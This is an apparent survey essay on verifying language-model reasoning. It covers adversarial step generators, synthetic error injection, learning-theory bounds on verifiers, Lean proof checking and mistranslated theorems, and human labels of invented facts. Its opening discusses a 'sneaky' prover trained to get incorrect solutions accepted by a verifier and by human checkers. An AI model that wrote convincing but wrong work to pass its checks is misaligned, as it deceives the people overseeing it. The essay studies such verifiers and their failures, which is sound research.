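In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to write full solutions to grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it accepted. Over repeated rounds, the verifier trained on the new solutions and became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at checking the sneaky ones. The game judged correctness only by the final answer, so, as with other outcome rewards, a solution could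 count as correct even if its reasoning was flawed.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, moved the contest to single steps. Both players start as Llama models with 8 billion parameters:

1. The generator receives a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it.
2. A rule-based program decides whether the new step is correct by comparing it with the original. It compares their symbolic forms, numbers and units, and also requires the two to be similar in length and wording.
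3. The verifier judges the step and earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.
4. The generator earns +1 if its step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the verifier catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct.

Half of the verifier's training examples are untouched reference steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so the verifier doesn't forget old errors while learning new ones.

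One problem shows how the errors became subtler. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it found the correct chance of a 2 in each case, 2/6 and 1/6, but took their unweighted average, 1/4. The first roll is odd only a third of the time, so the correct probability is 2/9.

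The labels depend on the rule-based program. The program can show that a step differs from the reference, but a valid step might differ too, and some of the program's checks do nothing when it can't convert the text into symbols. If the program marks a valid step as wrong, the generator earns a reward for producing steps like it.

Juneja and colleagues report that choosing steps with their verifier raised the accuracy of four larger models by an average of 3.4 points over the strongest competing trained verifier, but a simple average of their listed scores gives about 2.3 points. Both figures measure how often the final answers were right. They also found that their verifier agreed with human step labels from part of PRM800K more often than the alternatives did, which is better evidence that it judges reasoning.

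The verifier still missed theorems applied outside their conditions. It accepted a convergence test for alternating series on a series whose terms do not alternate one by one. It also accepted a proof that

*a*/(1 + *a*²) + *b*/(1 + *b*²) + *c*/(1 + *c*²) ≤ 3/2

for positive numbers that sum to 3. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function, but this function is concave only on part of the range. The result is true, since each term is at most 1/2, so a check of the conclusion would not have caught the error. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely managed to produce such errors. A verifier trained this way learns only from mistakes that its opponent can make. That may be why increasing the size of the generator improved results more than increasing the size of the verifier.

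### Do verifiers learn the style of artificial errors?

The main objection to artificial negatives is that a verifier may learn what they look like instead of what makes them wrong. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, saw this problem when they asked language models to insert realistic mistakes. The models often labeled their mistakes as mistakes or made ones that no solver would plausibly make, so a verifier could spot many of them by their tone.

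Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program to insert errors. They used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They first studied the mistakes that trained models made, then had the program copy the main types. In multiplication, for example, the program might carry a digit wrongly when adding 9,872 and 86,380 and get 106,252 instead of 96,252.

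A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four such errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models learned to produce that sentence and the correction but not the error. Wu and colleagues then gave the models solutions that stopped just after an error and recorded how often the models detected it.

| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
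|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The natural errors came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. The models did not always correct the errors they detected. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the natural ones, and it often repeated a mistake right after flagging it. Accuracy on whole multiplication problems rose by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third.

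The inserted errors seemed plausible. For 95% to 99% of the natural multiplication errors that Wu and colleagues checked, the program produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. But it put errors in random places, while a model makes them where the calculation is difficult for it.

This suggests an explanation other than style. A model's natural errors occur on steps it gets wrong, and a model that calculates a sum as 106,252 will probably accept that answer when asked to check it. Inserted errors mostly fall on steps the model can do correctly. This explanation fits multiplication, where checking a step is about as hard as doing it. It fits Sudoku less well, because checking a move is much easier than finding one, yet Qwen's detection rate fell furthest on Sudoku.

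The experiment tested whether small models could correct themselves, and a separate verifier might not miss the same errors as the solver. But it does show that a model can score well on artificial errors but poorly on natural ones, even when the artificial errors closely copy the natural types. PRISM's results were similar, with a large gain on inserted errors and no overall gain on natural ones. A test by Chi and Wang also fits this pattern. Training on 20,000 logic examples raised a Llama model's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to only 19.2, although the change from logic to mathematics may explain much of the weakness.

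Several of the controls in these studies only partly address the objection that constructed errors may be artificial. Matched pairs rule out differences between questions, but the altered step can still look artificial. Recomputing the later steps makes them consistent with the altered one, but the templates remain recognisable. Labels from a symbolic prover are reliable, but the errors may still be atypical. Training against a generator goes further, because the generator gets no reward for an error that the verifier can recognise by its style, but this only removes giveaways from errors the generator can produce.

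Having the same writer produce both the correct and the incorrect rationale in a pair is an easy improvement. Chi and Wang do this by translating both chains with the same wording. In Li and colleagues' method, the strong model rewrites a step only in the incorrect version. They could also have it paraphrase the same step correctly in the other version, so that signs of rewriting no longer predict the label. If a verifier rejects the correct paraphrases, it has learned to detect the strong model's rewriting.

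Only tests on natural errors that people have labelled can settle the objection. ProcessBench uses such errors, as does the comparison with human labels by Juneja and colleagues. Neither isolates the effect of artificial negatives, because the verifiers being compared also differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same verifier, one on natural negatives and the other on the same number of artificial ones, then test both on natural errors from a model that produced neither training set.

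## What can be proved about verifiers

Learning theory can give guarantees for every verifier trained in a certain way, under some assumptions about the data, whereas an experiment shows only how one verifier did on one test. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier that reads a problem and a list of steps, and answers "yes" if the last step is a legitimate inference from the problem and the earlier steps. The verifier does this after every step of a rationale, and its first "no" marks the first faulty step. Its answers after the true first error don't count, as with first-error labels.

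Suppose the problem is to solve √(*y* − 1) = 4, and a model writes:

1. Squaring both sides gives *y* − 1 = 16.
2. So *y* = 15.
3. The answer is 15.

Step 2 is the first faulty step, since *y* should be 17. A verifier makes a *soundness* mistake if it accepts step 2, and a *completeness* mistake, a false alarm about a single step, if it rejects step 1. A verifier can easily avoid either kind of mistake alone, by rejecting everything to be perfectly sound or accepting everything to be perfectly complete.

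### How many labelled rationales are enough

The simplest guarantee concerns a finite set *H* of candidate verifiers. It assumes that one candidate is perfect, that the rationales are independent draws from a fixed source, and that each has a correct label giving its first faulty step, if any. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all *m* labels. A bad candidate might agree with them by luck, so the question is how large *m* must be to make that unlikely:

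1. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on at least a share *ε* of the source's rationales. It gets one random rationale right with probability at most 1 − *ε*, and all *m* of them with probability at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is no more than e<sup>−*εm*</sup>.
2. There are at most |*H*| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |*H*| e<sup>−*εm*</sup>.
3. This probability is at most *δ* if *m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)).

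With one million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, *m* is 100 × (13.8 + 4.6), or roughly 1,850 labelled rationales. The number of candidates has little effect, since raising it to a billion increases *m* to only about 2,530. Halving the error rate doubles *m*.

This guarantee would not hold if the learner were trained on answer labels. The perfect verifier rejects an invalid rationale even when its answer is correct, but the answer label for that rationale is positive, so the learner would discard the perfect verifier.

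The bound is also far too loose to explain the verifiers people train in practice. A model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2<sup>64 billion</sup> possible settings, for which the formula gives a bound of over 4 trillion labelled rationales. For infinite sets of candidates, Balcan and colleagues replace ln |*H*| with a measure of the set's flexibility called the VC dimension, but this doesn't make large models look easier to train. Small models trained on PRM800K, which has far fewer labels, do much better than this worst case suggests.

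There is usually no perfect candidate either. Without one, the learner can only aim to come within *ε* of the best candidate's error rate, and the number of rationales it needs grows with 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*. With the constants in the proof, the same million candidates require about 382,000 rationales, and if the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time, the one the learner chooses may be wrong 11% of the time.

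### Rationales unlike those in training

The guarantee covers only new rationales from the same source as the training set. Using the verifier can change that source. If a model receives feedback that step 5 is faulty, it will probably rewrite that step and resubmit the rationale, which is then no longer a random draw from the original source.

Repeated attempts make a verifier more likely to accept a faulty rationale, even if the source stays the same. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of faulty rationales, and a model that cannot solve a problem submits 200 independent attempts. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 87%. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a similar effect in program synthesis, where running a program shows whether it is correct. When learned verifiers chose the best of many candidates, their relative soundness fell from 0.94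 to 0.32.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, called *trustable* verification. On all but a fraction *ε* of problems, the verifier must reject every faulty rationale, even those very unlike the training data. Only the problems still have to come from a fixed source. How hard this goal is to reach depends on how many correct rationales each problem has.

If each problem has only a few correct rationales and the learner sees them all, the earlier formula still holds, with *m* counting problems. The learner creates its own negatives by treating every departure from the listed rationales as an error. With 1,000 possible steps and a single correct rationale of ten steps, that gives 9,990 negatives per problem. This could work for a puzzle solver that always proceeds in the same way. It would not work for ordinary prose, because a step can take an enormous number of forms and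 any valid argument missing from the list would count as faulty.

Suppose each problem has many correct rationales and the learner sees one of them at random. The learner can keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the examples, and accept a new rationale only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the learner never accepts a faulty rationale. But it may reject many correct ones until it has seen enough examples, and the number it needs grows with |*H*| instead of ln |*H*|. With a million candidates, the learner needs up to about 690 million examples to accept at least 90% of correct rationales on 99% of problems, compared with the earlier 1,850.

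Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in general, though some sets of candidates are much easier. If the candidates differ only in which of 20 axioms they allow a rationale to use, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, of them. But the learner only has to collect the axioms that appear in correct rationales, so the requirement grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates.

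### Trading one mistake for the other

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same team, drops the assumption that rationales come from a fixed source. It studies *online* learning, in which rationales arrive one at a time and may be chosen by an adversary. The verifier names the first faulty step, an expert reveals the correct answer, and the verifier updates. Naming a step too late in the rationale is a soundness mistake, and naming one too early is a completeness mistake. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes over any sequence, however long.

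If wrongly accepting a step counts the same as wrongly rejecting one, a majority vote works well. The verifier accepts a step when at least half of the remaining candidate verifiers do. After each mistake, it discards every candidate that was wrong, which is at least half of those remaining, so a verifier that starts with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes.

A verifier that must never accept a faulty step can make far more mistakes than one allowed a single soundness mistake, which means accepting a faulty step once. Suppose there are a million possible steps, exactly one of them faulty, and a million candidate rules that each mark a different step as faulty. The stricter verifier has to reject every step it has not yet seen labelled, which can cause 999,999 false alarms. The other verifier can accept every step until it learns which one is faulty, so it makes only one mistake.

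Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a verifier has to learn which steps are faulty in two groups. It knows that 30 of the 100 steps in the first group are faulty, and one of the 10,000 in the second. The formula in *Verify to Amplify* gives the fewest total mistakes that any deterministic method can guarantee:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Total mistakes in the worst case |
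|---|---|
| 0 | 10,069 |
| 1 to 30 | 71 |
| 31 or more | 31 |

Allowing one accepted error here prevents almost 10,000 false alarms, and allowing up to 29 more prevents no others. The smallest possible total is 31 mistakes, but all of them could be accepted errors. For other sets of candidates, such as the rules of a river-crossing puzzle, perfect soundness adds no extra mistakes. A developer would therefore want to know how accepted errors trade off against false alarms before insisting that a verifier never accept an error, but nobody knows how to calculate this for a language model.

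### Making a weak solver stronger

If a verifier rejects a correct step, the model often only has to try again, while an accepted error can invalidate everything that depends on it. This asymmetry lets a verifier turn a weak solver into a strong one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever its previous steps are correct. It completes a 20-step rationale without error about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step, the model can retry only the step that failed, and it needs about 40 tries to complete all 20 steps.

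The method in *Verify to Amplify* learns the verifier from the solver's own attempts:

1. The solver proposes a next step, and the current verifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the solver tries again, up to a limit of 16 tries per step in this example.
2. An expert checks the verifier's decisions, and the verifier updates on a mistake.
3. After many problems, the developer tests the successive versions of the verifier on fresh problems and keeps one with low rates of both mistakes.
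4. In use, there is no expert. The system returns a rationale if the verifier accepts every step, and "I don't know" if it reaches the limit.

The probability of returning a faulty rationale is then at most the verifier's rate of soundness mistakes. False alarms mostly lead to "I don't know". The method also works with several solvers if, at each step, at least one has a decent chance of getting it right, so one might handle the calculus in a proof and another the geometry.

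The conditions are demanding. Checking every decision in the example could take 320 expert verdicts per training problem, though if a problem has a short, complete list of correct rationales, that list can replace the expert. The solver must also have a reasonable chance of continuing from every correct prefix it might write. A true step that doesn't help reach a solution breaks this condition, so the expert has to reject such steps as well as errors.

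A verifier can be trained on recordings of the solver working with a perfect verifier, but these don't show how the solver reacts to false alarms, because a perfect verifier never raises any. *Verify to Amplify* constructs a solver that, after a false alarm, often proposes a faulty step that is almost absent from the recordings. For this solver, training on recordings can require more examples than interactive training by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. The solver is contrived to prove the point, but in practice it is sensible to collect labels on what a solver writes in response to the verifier being trained.

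### Can each step be checked locally?

All these results assume that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. They do not require the finished rationale to answer the question. To test how much this leaves out, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, gave three models 866 questions that require combining several facts, along with the necessary evidence, and had people label all 2,598 responses.

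A Qwen model had to say whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. It correctly wrote that Norman Jewison (born 1926) directed *Moonstruck*, that Nicole Holofcener (born 1960) directed *Please Give*, and that Jewison was born first, but it then answered *Please Give* instead of *Moonstruck*.

Of the 684 unreliable responses, 539 contained at least one unsupported step, so perfect step-by-step checking would have caught 79% of them. In the other 145, every step was sound but the response failed as a whole. In 69 of these, the steps established the right answer but the model gave a different one. In 51, the reasoning addressed something other than the question, and in 25 it stopped before establishing an answer.

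Real verifiers did much worse. Chu and colleagues set each verifier's threshold to keep at least 95% of the reliable responses. Verifiers that compare claims with the evidence caught at most 11.0% of the 145 responses, but up to 40.8% of those with an unsupported step. A judge that checked only whether the steps led to the submitted answer caught 56.5% of the cases in which the model had given a different answer.

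The assumption partly holds if the final answer counts as a step. "So the answer is *Please Give*" doesn't follow from "Jewison was born before Holofcener", so a verifier could reject it. But the verifier has to compare the whole rationale with the question to judge that last step in general, which is hardly a local check.

Other errors have no obvious location. In examples from *Theoria* (2026), a solver reads "at most" as "at least" before it begins, and a term's meaning shifts slightly over several steps that each look acceptable. Long proofs have the same problem. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many AI agents work on research mathematics, reviews the assembled proof separately from its sections, because one section may rely on another's result under the wrong assumptions, or the proof may omit a case.

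### Formal proof checking

A verifier that uses a proof language does not have to learn what a valid step is. In Lean, the writer states a theorem in code and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference obeys fixed rules. The kernel is not trained on examples, so a rationale is no more likely to pass because it looks unlike earlier ones or sounds persuasive.

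Language models can now solve complex problems formally. Balcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the models were not good enough to do this, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and formalised it in Lean in another 17.

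The certainty applies to the theorem as written in code, which may not be the theorem that someone meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A closed interval such as the numbers from 0 to 1 is compact.)

| Version in Lean | What it states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If the set is not empty, some point in it has a value at least as high as every other point's. | True, and takes real work to prove |
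| Missing condition | The same, but for empty sets too. | False, since an empty set has no points |
| Quantifiers swapped | For every point, some point has a value at least as high. | True but trivial, since each point matches itself |

The second version does little harm on its own, because nobody can prove it and the failure is obvious. The third is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a one-line proof of what looks like a substantial theorem.

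Mismatches of this kind can be common. *From 67% to 97%* (Igor Rivin, 2026) examined an AI prover called Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Lean accepted a complete proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the question, so in about a third of cases the prover had proved a different theorem. Sometimes the fault is in the source, as with 18 of the 227 textbook statements collected for *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which were false as written or had lost necessary context. A translator that corrects such a statement without saying so improves the theorem but no longer translates it faithfully.

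A person can often check the translation of a theorem quickly, because the statement is much shorter than the proof. Willison's *1st August 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of ten results, with Lean versions, on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files contain no unproved gaps and no added axioms, but points out that a person still has to read each statement and decide whether it is the conjecture named in the title.

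Writing the statement before anyone attempts a proof is safer. Epoch AI, a research group, does this in a benchmark of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For each problem, a model must prove a fixed Lean statement or its negation. The statement could still be wrong, but the model cannot make its task easier by changing it.

A language model can also compare the two versions. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its model to match each clause of the English theorem to the code, then look for anything in the code that the English does not require. This reintroduces a learned verifier with no guarantee of soundness, though it has far less text to check.

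A formal proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the written rationale is valid, because Lean accepts any correct proof, whether or not it follows the argument in the text. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) gives an example from Euclid, in which a valid Lean proof uses symmetry and reproduces none of Euclid's steps. If Euclid's argument had contained an error, that proof would not have revealed it. Checking the rationale requires translating it step by step, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did to make their training labels, and any step can be mistranslated. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore has a model score how faithful each translated step is before the Lean result counts as evidence. The model checks for errors such as a reversed implication or a changed variable.

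Lean itself can also have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), found one that made Lean accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. This is a reason to recheck important proofs with a corrected version, but mistranslation is a much bigger worry.

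Outside mathematics, the larger gap is between the premises and the world. The model that compared the populations of Texas and California, using a false figure for Texas, could have backed up its inference with a line of Lean:

`example : (39.53 : ℚ) > 39.24 := by norm_num`

Lean accepts this line. Adding the states' names would not expose the false figure, because the populations would enter the proof as assumptions and the kernel cannot look them up.

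## Rationales labelled by people, and the problem of invented facts

In an early study, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), Ye and Durrett found that GPT-3 and similar models often wrote explanations that misstated the passage they were given or did not support the model's own answer. The factual claims in a rationale therefore need checking, which is harder when the rationale draws on the model's memory, because the reader has no passage to compare it with.

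### The REVEAL dataset

Jacovi and colleagues used their scheme to label rationales of this kind and published them as a dataset called REVEAL. It contains 1,002 rationales, with 3,360 steps in total, for 704 questions from four sources. Two sources are StrategyQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to chain facts together. Questions from the third are about whether sentences about sport are plausible, and those from the fourth require estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2, which are now several generations old, generated the rationales.

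Five annotators from a pool of 13 judged each item. Labelling a step took five to ten minutes, so the whole dataset needed between 1,400 and 2,800 hours of work. Agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some disputes were about how much a reader may infer. For example, annotators disagreed about "Maradona is a soccer player" when the evidence called him a former footballer.

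If no label for a step received at least three of the five votes, Jacovi and colleagues moved the whole rationale to a separate collection. This removed 224 rationales, or 18% of the original set, so REVEAL's main figures cover the clearer cases.

Annotators found full support for only 43.8% of the steps that brought in outside knowledge, while 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. Of the 1,002 rationales, 77.3% had at least one step that the evidence did not fully support, and 18.5% had a logical error. Only 200 (about 20%) passed every check, so about 3% failed on logic alone.

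That makes factual claims look like almost the whole problem, which is probably an exaggeration. Among the rejected StrategyQA rationales that Kawabata and Sugawara read, purely logical failures were about three times as common as purely factual ones. They studied a different model, and they asked whether claims were true, whereas REVEAL's annotators asked whether a few paragraphs supported the claims.

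### Judging steps or judging the whole

Jacovi and colleagues tested several language models as verifiers, along with a smaller T5 model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The table gives their macro-F1 scores.

| Verifier | Claim against evidence | Logic of a step | Whole rationale, one judgement | Whole rationale, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
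| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| T5 | 88.4 | 47.3 | – | – |

In the last column, the verifier judged each step separately, and a program rejected the rationale if any step failed. This method scored higher than a single overall judgement for every model. About 80% of the rationales were incorrect, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 44.4, higher than the scores of three of the four overall judgements.

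The overall judgements were too lenient. PaLM-2-L's F1 scores for the two classes imply that it rejected about 58% of the incorrect rationales when it judged them whole and about 80% when it judged them step by step. False alarms also rose, from about 7% to 14% of the correct rationales. A verifier can accept a flawed rationale because most of it is sound, but when it checks each step separately, the sound steps can't offset a bad one.

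The comparison favours the step-by-step method in two ways. First, the program applied the same rule that Jacovi and colleagues used to define a correct rationale. Second, their prompt for the overall judgement ended with "The answer is:" followed by a choice between correct and incorrect, which a model could read as a question about the final answer. Worked examples in the prompt should have reduced this confusion, but may not have removed it.

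The high scores for comparing claims with evidence are also easy to misread, because the verifiers received the evidence paragraphs. T5's 88.4 therefore measures how well it compares claims with evidence it is given. In real use, a verifier must first find the evidence.

These scores are out of date, as models have since become much better at checking logic. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that GPT-4 located the first error in 40.7% of a set of faulty logical deductions, while OpenAI's o3 located it in 82.7%. Wang and colleagues cite a score of 85.8 on the mathematical steps of Hard2Verify for GPT-5, which is no longer a recent model.

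Models seem to have improved less at comparing claims with sources, though the tests differ too much to be sure. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 73.1 at deciding whether a source supports a single fact, and the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.9. The sources included more than text, which makes the task harder than REVEAL's.

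*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) provides a newer set of human labels. The team gave ten models questions with the relevant passages, and had people label 2,044 steps from 437 of the resulting rationales. On questions that require chaining facts across passages, 44% to 49% of the steps were ungrounded (Pham and colleagues call them "unfaithful"). Of the rationales with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. These rates describe hard cases, because the team chose rationales on which three model judges disagreed. The human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82, perhaps because they had the complete passages.

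### Unsupported claims that are true

In REVEAL, 38.6% of the steps with outside knowledge were unsupported. When Jacovi and colleagues rechecked 40 of them, ten from each source of questions, they judged 19 false and 21 true.

For 13 of the true steps, the retrieved paragraph was relevant, but the reader needed a little more knowledge to use it. For example, one step stated that the computer scientist Deborah Estrin belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, while the evidence used the abbreviation "ACM". For six others, the search had returned nothing useful. One step made two claims, and the evidence supported only one of them. Another identified a basketball player only as "Brown", so the search looked for the wrong Brown.

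The reviewers made mistakes even on this second look. One step gives the volume of the oceans as 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> litres, which is about right. The reviewers marked it false, commenting that the oceans hold much more than 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> litres, so they apparently misread the exponent. They marked some other steps false just because they couldn't find a source, such as the claim that Jayantha Ketagoda has a wife called Jaya. The claim may well be invented, but failing to find a source doesn't prove that it is.

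With a sample of only 40, the share of false steps could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 63%. If it is near half, roughly one in five of all knowledge steps in REVEAL was true but unsupported. The 77.3% figure is therefore best read as the share of rationales that the annotators could not fully confirm, and the share with a false claim must be lower.

### Why invented facts are hard to catch

An invented fact can be consistent with the reasoning around it. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked what pattern of blood flow an ultrasound scan shows in the leg veins. The correct answer is single-phase. The model wrote that the flow has three phases, which is true of arteries. It then explained the three phases by the opening and closing of valves in the veins, a mechanism that does not exist, and chose the three-phase answer.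 The invented mechanism fits the other steps and makes the first error look better supported.

Doubts expressed early in a rationale can also disappear in later steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rationale by DeepSeek-R1 about a 1977 baseball season. It gave a player's statistics with the words "but I'm not sure", and later steps used the same numbers as fact.

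False facts may tend to produce wrong answers, which are easier to detect. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* on two sets of short factual questions. They extracted the facts from each rationale and checked each fact with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the rationales with only true facts led to right answers, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

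Part of that difference arises because hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers. The effect was smaller but still consistent among rationales for the same question. So false facts make a wrong answer more likely, but about three in ten of the rationales that contained one still reached the right answer. A label based only on the final answer would mark all of those rationales as correct.

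A verifier may also have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model that wrote the rationale. If a model wrongly states that Hubble was launched in 1992, a second copy of that model will probably accept the date. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) provides some evidence of this problem. When five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters checked their own steps while answering questions, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it fell from 80.7% to 75.1%.

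This evidence is indirect, because the prompt included the passages with the necessary facts. The models did not need to remember anything, so they must have failed at judging the steps. Kwon and colleagues trained a verifier from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it improved the answers, including those from the same Qwen model without that training. Training can therefore matter more than a separate store of knowledge. Search can also supply missing knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check facts it had written, and almost all of its verdicts were correct in a small human review. The review excluded claims on which the model gave no verdict.

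Logical checks can't help much with invented facts, as the false population of Texas showed. The Hubble error comes from a similar example by Chen and colleagues, in which a model must calculate how many years passed between the telescope's launch and 2025. The model subtracts 1992 from 2025 correctly, but the launch was in 1990.

A logical check can expose a false premise if the rationale contains another fact that conflicts with it. If the model had added that Hubble's twenty-fifth anniversary fell in 2015, the two dates could not both have been right. But a short rationale seldom includes such a fact. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) compared a judge's evaluations of reasoning about computer code with and without outside checks. Without them, the judge ranked solutions worse on both code-writing benchmarks. On one, Somers' D, a measure of association for which 0 means no relation, fell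 from 0.28 to −0.04.

Search works less well against invented facts, because there may be nothing to find. Many pages give the right launch date, which refutes the wrong one, but nobody writes pages to deny an invented wife or minor event. This problem is somewhat smaller than REVEAL's results suggest, because its evidence came from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia and a modern web search covers far more. Still, the search-based checker used by Gekhman and colleagues sometimes had to abstain, and they discarded the rationales where it did.

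Finally, an invented fact usually reads as smoothly as a true one. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model's own word probabilities can be used to detect its factual errors, on the theory that invented facts would get lower probabilities. They tried three such measures with two models on medical and biological questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, so none was much better than chance (0.5).

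Words such as "may" and "possibly" are a better sign of error when they appear. Zhao and colleagues' counts for one of the models imply that about half of the hedged steps on medical questions contained an error, compared with about a third of the unhedged ones. But hedged steps were rare and contained only about a tenth of all the errors, so a reader who distrusted only those steps would miss most errors.

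### False statements in mathematics

A false mathematical statement is often easier to catch, because a reader can check it by calculating. Von Recum and colleagues tested how well models recover from one. They took 600 competition problems that nine open models had all solved, and cut each model's correct reasoning short at one of five points. Another model then added a false mathematical statement, and the original model continued from there eight times.

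In one problem, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result that is 12 less than nine times the number. The planted statement was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. This is false for 11, since nine times 11 is 99, and 10 less than 511 is 501. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation, which gives 64.

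Most models recovered nearly every time, where recovery means that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. When von Recum and colleagues planted wrong steps up to five times in the same solution, the two strongest models still got more than 99% right. A false statement made the rest of the reasoning 11% to 22% longer for seven of the nine models, and much longer for the other two.

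Rewording the earlier reasoning without changing its content did more damage than the false statements, causing the most consistent drop in correct answers. The rewording had removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing about half as much doubt as usual. This suggests that recovery depends partly on the models' tendency to check their reasoning, which a change of style can suppress.

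The experiment doesn't directly compare mathematics with facts about the world. Von Recum and colleagues counted right answers, so a model that ignored the false statement scored as well as one that refuted it. Every model could also solve every problem beforehand, so it had the knowledge it needed to recover. A fairer comparison would include false historical facts in rationales for questions the model can otherwise answer, as well as false facts it can't check.

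The distinction between the two kinds of statement is also unclear. Some false mathematical claims pass checking, such as the claim that 481 is prime, which a trained verifier approved. And some facts about the world can be calculated. The ocean volume that the REVEAL reviewers rejected is the oceans' area, about 3.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, multiplied by their average depth, about 3,700 metres, but somebody has to look up those two figures.

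### Checking claims against sources

Most systems that check a rationale against outside sources go through the same five stages. The Hubble rationale can serve as an example.

1. **Extract the claims.** The system picks out the statements that a source could confirm or refute. "It went up in 1992" is one, and "let us work this out" is not. In 13 long rationales, Chen and colleagues found 1,171 checkable sentences out of 2,030.
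2. **Make each claim self-contained.** The system replaces "it" with "the Hubble Space Telescope", because a search engine sees only the claim. A name may need the same treatment, as "Brown" did. "Westworld", another example from REVEAL, could be a film or a television series.
3. **Search.** The system looks for passages about the claim. For REVEAL, one search method that matched meanings supplied two paragraphs, and another that matched words supplied the third.
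4. **Compare.** A model decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A page that says "launched in April 1990" contradicts the claim.
5. **Decide.** The system accepts the claim, rejects it, corrects it or asks the writer to try again.

An error at an early stage can spoil all the later ones. If the system fails to extract a claim, nobody checks it, and if the claim is ambiguous, a perfect comparison may use the wrong page. The systems also differ in what they do when they find no evidence either way:

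| Project | Unit | Sources | If nothing supports or contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | A sentence | Up to three Wikipedia paragraphs | The rationale fails |
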